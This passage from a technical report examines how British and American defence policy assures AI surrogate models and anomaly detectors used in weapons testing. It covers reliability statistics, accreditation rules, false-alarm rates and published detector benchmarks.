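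The British and American approaches are therefore similar, and differ mostly in the order of their steps. In its 2025 report on AI governance, the UK Ministry of Defence defines assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument. Both approaches share a weakness, which is that a risk owner still has to decide how many missed faults are too many. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no required level of performance or acceptable risk, and they leave methods and roles to each organisation.

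### Is it enough to match the old method?

Within limits, the ministry accepts the argument that a tool need only be as good as whatever it replaces. If existing performance targets are acceptable, it "may be appropriate" to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (paragraph 77). Where AI replaces older technology or human decisions, a team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before (paragraph 208).

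There is good reason to allow some errors. If engineers miss 10 per cent of faults when they read recordings by eye, it would be odd to reject a detector for missing 5 per cent. The ministry also accepts that some systems can tolerate individual errors if the overall outcome is acceptable, and that not allowing for this may unnecessarily lose the gains from AI (paragraph 207).

But often nobody has measured how well the old method works. Engineers may have read telemetry for thirty years without anyone knowing how many faults they overlooked, because an overlooked fault leaves no record. Any claim that the tool is "no worse than before" then relies on a guess about the old method, and people tend to guess generously about a method they trust. The directive does not cover this case. The obvious remedy is to plant faults and have engineers look for them without the tool before retiring the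 old method.

Showing that a detector is as good as the engineers takes more planted faults than people might expect. If engineers find 90 of 100 planted faults and the detector finds 92 of another 100, the detector looks slightly better, but at 95 per cent confidence it could still miss about five percentage points more than the engineers do. With the same percentages and 1,000 faults in each set, that possible shortfall almost disappears. If the old method is no longer in use, or a proper comparison would cost too much, the team should drop the equivalence argument and base the acceptable number of missed faults on the decision itself.

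Engineers and a detector can also have the same average miss rate but different patterns of error. Suppose the same fault appears in six recordings. If engineers have an independent one in ten chance of missing it in each recording, they will miss all six about once in a million cases. A detector that cannot recognise that fault will miss all six every time, even if its overall miss rate is lower than theirs. Equivalent overall performance is therefore not enough to support a safety claim about a particular fault.

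The argument is weakest when a surrogate replaces live firings. In the ministry's example, route planning, a machine's plan replaces a person's. A surrogate for live firings instead replaces a measurement with a prediction. The 22-shot test has a weakness, but engineers can calculate how often a poor missile would pass it. They cannot do this for the surrogate unless they have tried it on missiles that turned out to be bad. A surrogate that replaces a slower simulation is easier to defend, because both make predictions that the team can compare with the same firings.

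Sometimes the team cannot produce enough evidence by any method. The ministry calls the risk in the assurance process itself "assurance risk". It grows when requirements are vague, the AI is too complex or its behaviour keeps changing. Where this risk is too great, AI "must not be adopted" (paragraph 206). The paragraph includes no threshold or designated decision-maker, so in practice the risk owner or the approving body has to recognise when the risk is too great. A fairly clear example would be a surrogate that predicts the pressure in twenty-year-old rocket motors from firings of new ones, when no old motors remain to check it against.

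## Surrogates that replace firings and simulations

The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) calls a surrogate a metamodel when engineers fit it to a slow computer simulation instead of to firings. A metamodel inherits the faults of its simulation. If the simulation overstates the missile's hit rate by four percentage points, and the metamodel can be two points above the simulation, the metamodel's prediction may be six points too high. If a report gives only the two-point difference, readers learn how closely the metamodel matches the simulation but not how accurately either predicts the weapon's performance.

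### Building a surrogate

Suppose the launcher of the invented missile has a reusable electronic sight that must be ready within ten seconds of switch-on at any temperature from −30 °C to +40 °C. Each test in a climate chamber takes a day because the sight has to cool or warm all the way through. The team wants a surrogate that predicts the start-up time so that the team can book fewer days in the chamber.

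The team first chooses the inputs, such as temperature, battery charge and the age of the sight. This takes both statisticians and engineers who know the equipment, because a surrogate cannot account for a variable that is not among its inputs. If every test used a new battery and battery age is not an input, the surrogate will predict new-battery performance even for a sight with an old battery.

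The next step is to design a set of tests that varies the inputs deliberately. Five inputs at two settings each give 32 combinations, and a well-chosen half of them, 16 tests, can still separate the main effects. But two settings per input can show only a straight-line trend, so these tests would miss a start-up time that climbs steeply at one end of an input's range. For a simulation that always gives the same output for the same inputs, the guidebook recommends space-filling designs, which spread the runs across the whole range with as few gaps as possible.

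The team then fits a model that suits the output. The US Department of Defense recommends a Gaussian process for simulations with smooth, repeatable output. For output that varies at random, it recommends a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. A simulation of missile hits usually includes random effects such as gusts of wind, so under this advice its metamodel should be an additive model.

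Finally, the team checks the surrogate against results held out from fitting, for the reasons given in the last section. The check should cover the stated uncertainty as well as the prediction. If the surrogate gives a 95 per cent range for each of 20 held-out tests, about 19 results should fall inside their ranges. This check is fairly weak, because a surrogate whose ranges capture only 90 per cent of results would still get at least 19 of the 20 inside about 39 per cent of the time.

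### What a Gaussian process calculates

A Gaussian process predicts a new result from the tested ones, giving more influence to tests in similar conditions. A formula called a kernel defines similarity. For two temperatures a and b, a common choice is

k(a, b) = τ² × exp(−(a − b)² / λ)

Here τ sets how far results typically vary from their average, and λ sets how quickly the similarity decreases as the temperatures get further apart. A test at 15 °C still has some influence on the prediction for 0 °C if λ is large, but almost none if λ is small.

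For a new temperature, the prediction and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) are

prediction = m + k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

variance = τ² − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*

In these formulas, y is the list of measured results and m is the average that engineers assume before seeing any. K is a table of the kernel values between every pair of tested temperatures, and k\* lists the kernel values between the new temperature and each tested one. The symbol ᵀ turns k\* from a column into a row. σ² measures the scatter between repeated measurements, and multiplying it by the identity matrix I adds it only to the diagonal of K. Inverting the resulting table (⁻¹) keeps two tests at nearly the same temperature from counting as two separate pieces of information. The variance formula covers only uncertainty in the underlying curve, so predicting a single new measurement requires adding σ².

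This example uses three tests to show the arithmetic, though a real team would run more. Suppose the sight takes 6 seconds to start at −10 °C and 4 seconds at both 15 °C and 40 °C. The team assumes an average of 5 seconds, sets τ to 1 second and λ to 1,250, and ignores measurement scatter. The formula gives the three tests weights of 0.61, 0.55 and −0.14 for a prediction at 0 °C. The results differ from the assumed average by +1, −1 and −1 seconds, so the predicted start time is 5 + 0.61 − 0.55 + 0.14 = 5.2 seconds.

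| Temperature | Predicted start-up | 95% range | True start-up (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 5.2 s | 4.9 to 5.5 s | 5.1 s |
| −30 °C | 6.4 s | 5.2 to 7.5 s | 14 s |
| −60 °C | 5.3 s | 3.4 to 7.3 s | Does not start |

At 0 °C, between two tests, the surrogate predicts accurately. At −30 °C it predicts that the sight will pass comfortably, but the sight fails. The liquid in the display thickens below about −20 °C, and no test was cold enough to show this. At −60 °C the surrogate predicts a shorter time than at −30 °C, because far from any test the weights shrink towards zero and the prediction returns towards the assumed average of 5 seconds.

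People often recommend Gaussian processes because their uncertainty grows outside the data, but here it grows far too little. With these settings, the upper end of the range never exceeds about 7.7 seconds, however low the temperature. The measured results do not appear in the variance formula. They affect the uncertainty only through the choice of τ, λ and σ, and three mild tests gave the team no reason to choose a τ large enough for a 14-second start. The 95 per cent range is therefore correct only if the sight behaves in the cold much as it does in the warm, which is what the team needed to find out.

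### Other models and their failures

An additive model for the sight would have the form

start-up time = α + a₁(temperature) + a₂(battery age) + noise

where α is a constant and each a is a fitted curve. An engineer can plot each curve and see whether it makes sense. The weakness is that the model adds the effects separately unless somebody includes a term for the combination. If cold alone adds two seconds and an old battery alone adds one, the model predicts three extra seconds for an old battery in the cold, even if the real figure is eight.

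A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers in those layers until the outputs match the results. Networks can handle images, whole sensor recordings and very large data sets. Fitting a standard Gaussian process to twice as much data takes about eight times as long, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of results. But an ordinary network gives a single number with no range. Engineers often train several networks and treat the spread of their outputs as the uncertainty. This can fail badly when all the networks were trained on the same mild-weather tests and so give the same wrong answer.

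A common type of neural network extrapolates in a straight line outside its training data. The sight's start-up time rose by two seconds as the temperature fell from 15 °C to −10 °C, and continuing that slope to −30 °C gives 7.6 seconds. This is closer to the true value than the Gaussian process's prediction of 6.4 seconds, but it is still a pass.

Teams can also combine a few costly tests with many cheap simulation runs. A usual form is

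costly result = ρ × cheap result + δ

where ρ is a scaling factor and δ is a correction that may vary with the conditions. Suppose a simulation of the sight's electronics gives a time half a second too short at each of the three tested temperatures. The team learns to add half a second. If the simulation gives 6.5 seconds at −30 °C, the combined model predicts 7.0. But the simulation does not include the liquid in the display, and another thousand runs would not put it there. One day in the chamber at −30 °C would reveal the problem.

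These methods give 6.4, 7.6 and 7.0 seconds for −30 °C. All three predictions are based on the same three tests, so their agreement might reassure a reviewer more than it should.

### Published uses

A well-documented example is the use of surrogates to estimate the drag on satellites in low orbit. Drag depends on a satellite's shape, its orientation and the thin gas around it, and detailed simulations are too slow for routine orbit prediction. Mehta, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling satellite drag coefficients with response surfaces*, fitted surrogates to such simulations. They first tried the method on a sphere, where an exact answer exists, and found a typical error below 0.3 per cent. For the Hubble Space Telescope, the GRACE satellite and the International Space Station, errors were about 0.6 to 1.0 per cent.

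Trying the method first on a case with a known answer is good practice that test teams could copy. For the real spacecraft, though, these errors describe how closely the surrogates match the simulation, not drag measured in orbit. Sun, Gramacy and colleagues (2019) report in *Emulating satellite drag from large simulation experiments* that the computation Gaussian processes require had limited the earlier surrogates to a narrow range of inputs. To cover the full range for Hubble and GRACE at the desired accuracy, they needed about 70,000 processor-core hours of simulations and a method that fits many local models. An error of one per cent is therefore of little use to a test team unless they also know the range of inputs over which it holds.

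Savage (2023) reports that Project Zeus, a British defence trial held in October 2023 at Radnor Range in Wales, used a layered digital copy of the range to generate evidence about autonomous systems, then tested and validated that evidence in live trials. The digital range is a full simulation, not a fast statistical model, but the same order of work would suit a surrogate, because predictions made before a live trial are harder to adjust afterwards, whether deliberately or not.

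### Why 40 trials and 19 predictions are not 59 trials

Suppose the requirement is that the sight starts in time on at least 95 per cent of occasions, and the team must show this with 95 per cent confidence. If each trial succeeds with probability R, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, the team needs enough trials that a sight with reliability R or worse would have at most a 1 − C chance of passing them all:

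Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the smallest number of trials without a failure is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

With reliability and confidence both at 0.95, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 trials. The same formula gave the 22 missile shots for 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence. It assumes that every trial succeeds, and its result applies only to the conditions in which the trials took place.

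A team with 40 successful trials might use its surrogate to predict the results of 19 more and, if every prediction is a success, report 59 successes. The predictions add no new observations, because the team trained the surrogate on the 40 trials it has already counted. If predictions could count as trials, the team could generate a thousand in a few seconds and, with the 40 real trials, appear to show a reliability of 99.7 per cent.

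The trials must also be independent, but if the surrogate does not account for a fault, all 19 predictions will share the same error. Predicting that a trial will probably succeed is also not equivalent to observing a success. If the surrogate gives each of 19 trials a 97 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 19 succeed is 0.97¹⁹, or about 56 per cent, yet the team would have recorded 19 passes.

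The 40 trials alone support a weaker claim of about 92.8 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, or 95 per cent reliability at 87 per cent confidence. Sometimes the most sensible step is to ask the risk owner whether that is enough.

Validated model evidence can also show which conditions to test in. If good evidence shows that reliability is lowest at −30 °C, the team can run all 40 trials at that temperature and apply the result to milder weather, where the sight should do at least as well. The reliability figure then comes from the trials, and the team uses the model only to identify the worst condition.

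Engineers can also use the measured times instead of recording only passes and failures. Suppose they replace the display, and 40 of the new sights, tested at −30 °C, take 7.0 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the times follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, standard tables give a multiplier of about 2.13 for 40 measurements. The team can then be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of sights start within 7.0 + 2.13 × 0.8 = 8.7 seconds. This meets the requirement with 40 trials and no predictions. However, the result depends on the times being normally distributed, and a manufacturing defect in one sight out of thirty could make that assumption false without appearing in the sample. A surrogate could help extend the measured margin to temperatures between those tested.

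A team can also combine the two kinds of evidence openly through Bayesian statistics, which update an earlier belief with new data. The Department of Defense's instruction on operational testing encourages such methods for using data from several sources. In the simplest version, the team argues that the surrogate's record justifies a starting belief equivalent to a certain number of successful trials, which would have to be about 19 to close the gap here. A reviewer can ask why the number is 19 rather than five, and whether the surrogate has ever correctly predicted a failure. The report should give the result with and without the starting belief, so that the risk owner can see how much of the confidence came from the chamber.

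### What accreditation involves

*DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), the US Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61, divides the checking of a model into three activities. Verification determines whether the model matches its developer's description and specification. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation officially certifies that it is acceptable for that use. For the sight's surrogate, verification should find a programmer's mistake in converting temperatures, and validation should find that the surrogate omits the effect of the thickening liquid, if somebody runs a cold test.

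The effort should reflect the importance of the decision, but the instruction requires a record of at least the model's version, its intended use, the criteria it had to meet, the sources and dates of its data, its limitations, and the person or body that accredited it. Retraining the surrogate creates a new version, so a careful team would not assume that the old accreditation still applies.

The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.102, gives much more detailed rules for operational and live-fire tests. The operational test agency accredits models for operational tests, and the live-fire organisation accredits them for live-fire tests. Each starts by writing an accreditation plan, which sets the acceptable uncertainty before anyone has seen the results. Accreditation covers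 only the conditions for which validation is complete, so a surrogate validated only from −10 °C to +40 °C cannot provide official results for −30 °C.

Neither document has a separate standard for learned models. The instruction does not mention machine learning, and the manual mentions AI mainly as a tool that may help people check models. But the manual bars testers from validating a model with data used to "create, fit, or train it", a rule that fits learned models well. The manual also allows teams to use metamodels to understand a simulation's results across many conditions and to help quantify their uncertainty. It neither endorses nor forbids using a metamodel's output in place of firings. A metamodel that replaces firings has to pass the same checks as the simulation it is based on.

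The manual says planners should collect live data to keep extrapolation to a minimum. Where there are no live data, analysts must discuss the model's results in the context of its limitations, and the gap may prevent accreditation for those conditions. A well-established physical law can sometimes justify extrapolating further if the team quantifies the uncertainty. For example, a law relating the liquid's thickness to temperature, confirmed in a laboratory, would be a much better reason to trust a prediction for cold conditions than a smooth curve fitted to warm tests. The manual also allows a team to validate a model in parts when it cannot test the whole, and the laboratory measurement could cover one of those parts.

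### Agreement with a few firings

Teams often compare a surrogate's predictions with live results using a significance test, which checks whether the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. With few firings, a bad surrogate can easily pass. Suppose the surrogate predicts a 93 per cent hit rate in the cold and the team fires ten missiles as a check. At the usual 5 per cent level, the team would reject the surrogate only if seven or fewer hit. If the true hit rate were 70 per cent, eight or more would hit about 38 per cent of the time, and the team could then report that it found no significant difference.

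The manual addresses this by requiring planners to justify the number of trials, for example with a power analysis, which calculates how often a check would detect an error of a given size. The department's test offices also treat significance tests in their guidebook as an aid to a decision rather than the decision itself.

The guidebook describes the Model Validation Level, a score from 0 to 9 that combines how closely a model agrees with its comparison data, how trustworthy those data are (their authority), and how much of the intended range they cover. The score cannot exceed the authority of the best comparison data, which is 2 for physics predictions and 8 for live tests of the system. A metamodel checked only against a physics simulation can score at most 2, however closely it copies the simulation. This cap is useful because metamodels often achieve errors of one per cent, which can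 make them look better validated than they are. A single score can still hide poor agreement in part of the range, and the department recommends using other methods alongside it.

### When a model may replace a live test

American policy lets accredited models supplement live testing but not replace it entirely. The manual's examples of acceptable uses include enemy weapons that testers cannot obtain and scenarios too large or dangerous to stage. It also allows for "other defensible constraints", and the guidebook includes prohibitively expensive tests. Neither sets a price at which a test becomes too expensive, so a programme could argue that its 22 cold shots are.

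A programme has much less room to drop live testing altogether than to reduce it. The Department of Defense's instruction requires dedicated operational and live-fire events and adds model results "as appropriate". Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code, an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation does not count as the operational test required for a major programme. A surrogate can therefore replace some of the shots in a test, but not the whole test. Developmental tests do not have the same protection.

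In the December 2023 edition of the directive in *JSP 939 Defence Policy for Modelling & Simulation (M&S)* (2023), the UK Ministry of Defence judges models mainly by whether they give value for money across defence. Its eight "coherence principles" cover matters such as reusing existing models, following common data standards and keeping suitable documentation, but none requires a model to agree with live results. Verification, validation and accreditation appear only in a list of the Defence Simulation Centre's functions, with the words "as appropriate". A surrogate's compliance with JSP 939 therefore doesn't show a risk owner that anybody has accepted its predictions.

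That edition applies to computer models that people might network or reuse in other simulations. A surrogate built for one trial and then deleted could arguably fall outside it, but a surrogate of a missile in long service probably has some potential for reuse. For operational analysis, the directive gives precedence to the *Aqua Book*, the government's general guidance on producing sound analysis.

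The accompanying guidance had a section for testing and another for AI and machine learning, but in each the UK Ministry of Defence had written only that the relevant community would own the section and fill it "in due course". The record of changes to the ministry's *Defence policy for modelling and simulation (JSP 939)* (2018) shows that both parts of the policy were replaced in January 2025 and that the guidance grew from 35 pages to 47, so the ministry may have filled some of these gaps. In its testing reform paper, updated in January 2026, the ministry still promised to bring JSP 939 into line with its plans for mixing live and simulated tests. It also acknowledged that ranges often lack the equipment or configuration to capture and easily share data for validating models.

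Under the 2023 edition, a British team would have had to rely on JSP 936 for its duties on evidence and could have borrowed its methods from the American manual. The largest practical difference is that the manual makes a test organisation responsible for accreditation, whereas JSP 936 leaves the judgement to the risk owner, who may belong to the programme that wants fewer firings.

### The decisions people have to make

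Before anyone sees a prediction, people have to agree on the region of inputs in which they will accept one. Separate limits for each input are not enough. If a team tested new batteries in the cold and old batteries in the warm, its data cover the full range of temperatures and battery ages but include no old batteries in the cold. The permitted region should leave out that combination. Under the American manual, the accrediting organisation decides the region. A British risk owner could decide it on the advice of an engineer who knows the equipment.

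The error limit should depend on the decision the surrogate supports, not on the accuracy it achieves. If the requirement is a 90 per cent hit rate and the surrogate predicts 93 per cent, an error of more than three points could turn a failure into a pass. If it predicts 98 per cent, the error would have to exceed eight points. The limit should therefore apply to the upper end of the likely error, measured where the surrogate is least accurate within the permitted region rather than averaged across it.

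Some tests should stay live whatever the surrogate predicts. The strongest candidates are tests at the extremes of the permitted region and in conditions where predicted performance is lowest or uncertainty is widest. Tests in a few randomly chosen conditions are also valuable, because nobody can tune the surrogate to pass them. After changing a battery or display, the team should test the new part live before using the surrogate again. It should also keep enough missiles and range time in reserve to restore cancelled firings.

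The last decision is who acts when a prediction and a firing disagree. The manual requires reports to discuss how well a model's results agree with later live data, and requires the programme manager to track the model's deficiencies. It does not specify who must stop using the model, or when. Under a workable rule, the test lead would keep the firing result as measured and suspend predictions for similar conditions. The engineer responsible for the model would then look for the cause, and the accrediting organisation, or the risk owner in Britain, would decide whether the surrogate can be used again.

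The team has to define in advance what counts as disagreement, because some mismatch is normal. If the surrogate's 95 per cent ranges are accurate, at least one of 20 measurements will fall outside its range about 64 per cent of the time, and four or more will do so less than 2 per cent of the time. The team could investigate every measurement outside its range and withdraw the surrogate after four, or after one if the result threatens safety. Hits and misses are harder to judge, since a single miss is consistent with a predicted hit rate of 93 per cent. If that prediction were right, three misses in the first five cold shots would happen only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so that result would justify stopping.

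When a firing disagrees with the surrogate, the team may be tempted to declare the firing faulty and exclude it, or to retrain the surrogate on it and point out that the new version fits. Excluding the firing requires evidence of a fault that would have led the team to exclude a favourable result as well. Retraining is often the right repair, but under the manual's rule that firing can no longer help to validate the surrogate, so the team has to fire again.

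## Anomaly detection in test data

When a test firing doesn't match a surrogate model's prediction, engineers have to find out whether the missile, the instruments or the model was wrong. An anomaly detector can speed up the search by flagging the recordings that look least like the others. But a flag can also tempt engineers to set aside an awkward result, because it can look like a neutral reason for doing so.

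### From a recording to a written finding

The detector's input may be telemetry from a flight, an X-ray image of a shell, or the log of a sensor on the test range. Engineers first prepare the data, for example by putting sensors with different sampling rates on a common clock. The detector then calculates a score for each record, or for each short stretch of one, and a higher score means a larger departure from normal. If the score exceeds a threshold people set in advance, the software raises an alarm. An engineer then examines the record and notes whether the cause was a fault in the weapon, a fault in the instruments, or an unusual event that involved no fault.

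Preparing test data can remove a fault before the detector runs. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on satellite telemetry resampled every 10 or 30 seconds. A two-second disturbance could disappear between those readings. An anti-tank missile's flight may last less than 30 seconds, so a test team would need much shorter intervals. The engineer who investigates an alarm should also open the original recording, not the resampled one.

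### How a detector calculates its score

Distance-based methods measure how far a recording is from the average of normal ones. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of readings and μ is the list of their normal averages. Σ is a table of how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together.

Suppose the pressure and casing temperature of a launch motor normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1. If the pressure is one standard deviation above average and the temperature one below, the distance is 4.5. The second combination is much more unusual even though each reading is closer to its own average, so an alarm that checks each sensor separately would miss it.

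Reconstruction methods usually use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a recording into a few numbers and rebuilds it. Engineers train it on normal recordings, and the anomaly score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt recording. The network should rebuild a fault badly because it never learned the fault's shape, although a very flexible network may rebuild some faults well enough to miss them. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained on 850,000 samples from a satellite with four reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn it. Its developers tested the autoencoder by adding noise, offsets and steps to the telemetry.

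Forecasting methods predict each reading from earlier ones and use the size of the error as the anomaly score. They have trouble with events that depend on a human decision. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, found this problem when they tested Telemanom, a forecasting detector, on data from a mission where operators sent many commands that could not be predicted from the telemetry. A missile under a gunner's control would pose the same problem unless the detector's inputs included the gunner's commands.

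Engineers can also train a classifier on labelled examples of faults, but it cannot reliably recognise kinds of fault missing from those examples. It is unclear which approach is more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found that classifiers did better overall on European Space Agency (ESA) data. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) reports that a method without labels matched or beat supervised ones on data from the same agency. That method retrains every month, which suits a new satellite with little history. In a long trial, though, a slowly worsening fault could enter the training data, and the detector could come to treat it as normal.

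### Few faults to learn from

A team can train a detector on normal recordings alone, but still needs examples of faults to test it. *Energetic Defects Characterization (EDC)* (Aguirre and Gerardi, 2022), a set of slides, describes a US Army project to find defects in explosive fillings. The slides estimate that about one munition in 217 in the project's main X-ray set was defective, and list 58 images of cracks but only eight of foreign material. If a detector found seven of those eight, the team could be 95 per cent confident only that it finds more than about 53 per cent of foreign-material defects.

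The labels may also be wrong, which would make any error rate measured against them less reliable. An expert confirmed anomalies in some of the Army images labelled "non-defective", although these were possibly too slight to fail the specification. Harvey, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Defect characterisation in ICT scanned energetic materials using machine learning*, measured this problem at QinetiQ with scans of solid rocket propellant. Two experts agreed on 87.5 per cent of cracks, but the trained, non-expert staff who labelled most of the data agreed with the experts on only 15 per cent.

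Simulation can supply more faults, but someone has to decide how obvious to make them. In *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems*, Engelstad, Darr and colleagues (2026) simulated 15,000 runs of a system that pressurises a rocket's propellant tank, with 24 kinds of anomaly. At first, they could not identify about 40 per cent of the leaks in two of these classes, either statistically or by human observation. The team adjusted the simulated leaks and used a distance-based detector to correct the labels.

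With the corrected labels and some manual adjustments, the final classifier had a precision (the share of alarms that are real) of 0.916 and a recall (the share of real faults that raise an alarm) of 0.858. With the original labels, recall was only 0.665. It makes sense not to train a model on leaks that leave no trace in the data, but the higher score partly measures agreement with the detector that supplied the labels, and it is a poor measure of how well the classifier detects faint leaks. A test team should ask for both a detector's recall and the smallest fault it can find.

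### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a test programme has 10,000 records, and 20 of them contain faults. A detector that catches 95 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good records would catch 19 faults and miss one. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,980 good records, so only 19 of its roughly 119 alarms, or 16 per cent, would be real.

Five alarms in six are false even though the detector is right about 99 good records in every 100, because there are 499 good records for every faulty one. If π is the share of records with faults, s the share of faults caught and f the share of good records flagged, then

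precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

Precision therefore depends on the data as well as the detector. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that rare classes might need to be over-represented in machine-learning data (paragraph 157), which is reasonable for training. But if half the records in a test set contained faults, this detector's precision on that set would be 99 per cent. A supplier could honestly quote that figure to a trials unit, where five of the detector's six alarms would then be false.

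Scoring a recording in many stretches makes a false alarm more likely. Engelstad and colleagues set their cut-off so that 99 per cent of normal stretches would fall below it. They based it on the simulated normal runs because a cut-off based on the bell curve would often have been too low. If a good recording has 100 stretches, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exceeding the cut-off, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 per cent. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring stretches resemble each other, but a team should still measure false alarms per recording as well as per stretch.

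*Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (2020) warns that even a small false-alarm rate can overwhelm spacecraft operators and defeat the detector's purpose. The workload in the invented programme is more manageable. At fifteen minutes each, its 119 alarms take about 30 hours to review, while reading all 10,000 records would take 2,500 hours. Reviewing only the alarms is worthwhile if the engineer examines all of them with equal care.

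### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more faults but takes more of the reviewers' time. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures.

| Threshold | Faults caught | False alarms | Review time | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 10 | 6.5 hours | 4 |
| Middle | 19 | 100 | 30 hours | 1 |
| Low | 20 | 998 | 255 hours | 0 |

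Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about eight hours of review for each extra fault found. Lowering it from middle to low adds 225 hours and finds one more fault. Those 225 hours are worthwhile if missing the fault would later cause 1,000 hours of repair work, but not if it would cause 100.

Comparing hours is not enough when a missed fault could injure someone. The risk owner should then decide how many missed faults are tolerable, and the team should set the threshold and find enough reviewers to match. A busy team may instead be inclined to raise the threshold until it has time to review all the alarms. Such a change is easy to miss because thresholds are often stored in a settings file outside the model, as Smith, Martinez and colleagues point out in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* when discussing how an attacker could subvert a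 system. Changing the threshold should therefore require the same approval as changing the model.

The ESA benchmark illustrates the trade-off. On six channels of one mission, Telemanom had a precision of 0.148 and a recall of 0.894. With a pruning step that discards weaker detections, precision rose to 0.999 and recall fell to 0.424. The pruned version scored much higher on the benchmark's main metric, F0.5, which gives more weight to precision than to recall. Under F2, a similar metric that favours recall, the two versions would be almost level, at 0.48 with pruning and 0.45 without. Satellite operators have good reason to dislike false alarms, but a team looking for faults that could hurt a soldier should consider whether F0.5 suits its purpose before adopting it.

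The low recall is also less serious than it looks, because the benchmark's events include planned manoeuvres and resets as well as genuine anomalies. The pruned version did much better on genuine anomalies alone.

### Results on flight, space and munition data

The published results closest to weapons testing are mixed, and many come from simulated faults. Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019), in *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, tested a detector on real flights of a fixed-wing aircraft. The detector continually re-estimated how the aircraft responded to its inputs and checked for a mismatch. Over 22 test flights that included eight types of actuator failure, it had a precision and a recall of 88.23 per cent. That recall is consistent with finding 15 of 17 failures, in which case one more miss would have lowered it to 82 per cent.

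*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) describes a system that combines 44 rules with a majority vote among five models. In a simulator, the system detected an average of 93.84 per cent of anomalies across six types of fault. People rated how well they could understand the anomalies it found at an average of 6.6 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the raw data. This is useful for test teams because an engineer who cannot tell why a recording was unusual will struggle to do more than accept or ignore the alarm.

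In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) describe a method for space launchers that combines an autoencoder with classifiers and a check for unfamiliar data. They tested the method only on simulated data and call it a promising first step that still needs real data.

Detectors often perform poorly on real satellite telemetry when they monitor many channels. The pruned Telemanom's precision fell from 0.999 to 0.05 when it was run on all of the first ESA mission's channels, and some of the harder events were missed by all the algorithms that Kotowski and colleagues tried. On the second mission, engineers had labelled 613 rare but normal events and only 31 anomalies, and no algorithm accurately identified the nine anomalies in the test data. Weapons trials present the same difficulty because testers deliberately create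 rare conditions. A detector trained on data from mild weather will flag the first firing at −30 °C as abnormal even if the missile works perfectly.

A single summary figure can make a useless detector look good. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, a neural network found only about 1 per cent of anomalies on a small set of channels, yet its reported accuracy was 90 per cent. It could have reached that figure only if the normal data it did not flag counted as correct results.

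The Army's munition results show the same problem in a setting where lives are at stake. The autoencoder caught 275 of 349 defective munitions, missed 74, and raised 9,947 false alarms, about 36 for each defect it caught. Its accuracy was 87 per cent, but software that never raised an alarm would have scored 99.6 per cent. Aguirre and Gerardi call the result "unacceptable performance given the stakes", and they planned to add a stage that measures each suspected defect against the military specification. A year later, William & Mary's *Using Machine Learning for Defect Characterization* (2023), a notice for a talk by Gerardi, still described the method as under development and as a complement to existing tests.

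QinetiQ's results look better but are for a narrower task. Harvey and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise three kinds of defect, and it reached a weighted mean average precision of 84 per cent. It can process a typical scan in about 26 minutes, whereas a human analyst needs days. But the data held 78,247 examples of voids and only 790 of cracks, so missing every crack would lower the weighted score by about one percentage point. The team also divided the images at random, so neighbouring slices through the same void may be in both the training and the validation data. The classifier does not cover debonding, the separation of propellant from the motor's lining, which Harvey and colleagues call critical.

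Materials Evaluation (2026), an inspection journal, reports that regulation has kept automated defect recognition and AI from coming into common use in the aerospace industry.

### Benchmarks that flatter detectors

Suppliers may support a detector with scores on public benchmarks, but many of these scores mean little. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, solved 316 of the 367 problems in a popular Yahoo benchmark with single lines of code. In about half of the NASA examples, the anomaly differed from normal readings by orders of magnitude. Wu and Keogh also found wrong labels and unrealistically dense anomalies, including NASA examples in which a single marked anomaly covered more than half of the test data. They also noted that faults often come at the end of a recording, so software that just flags the end can score well.

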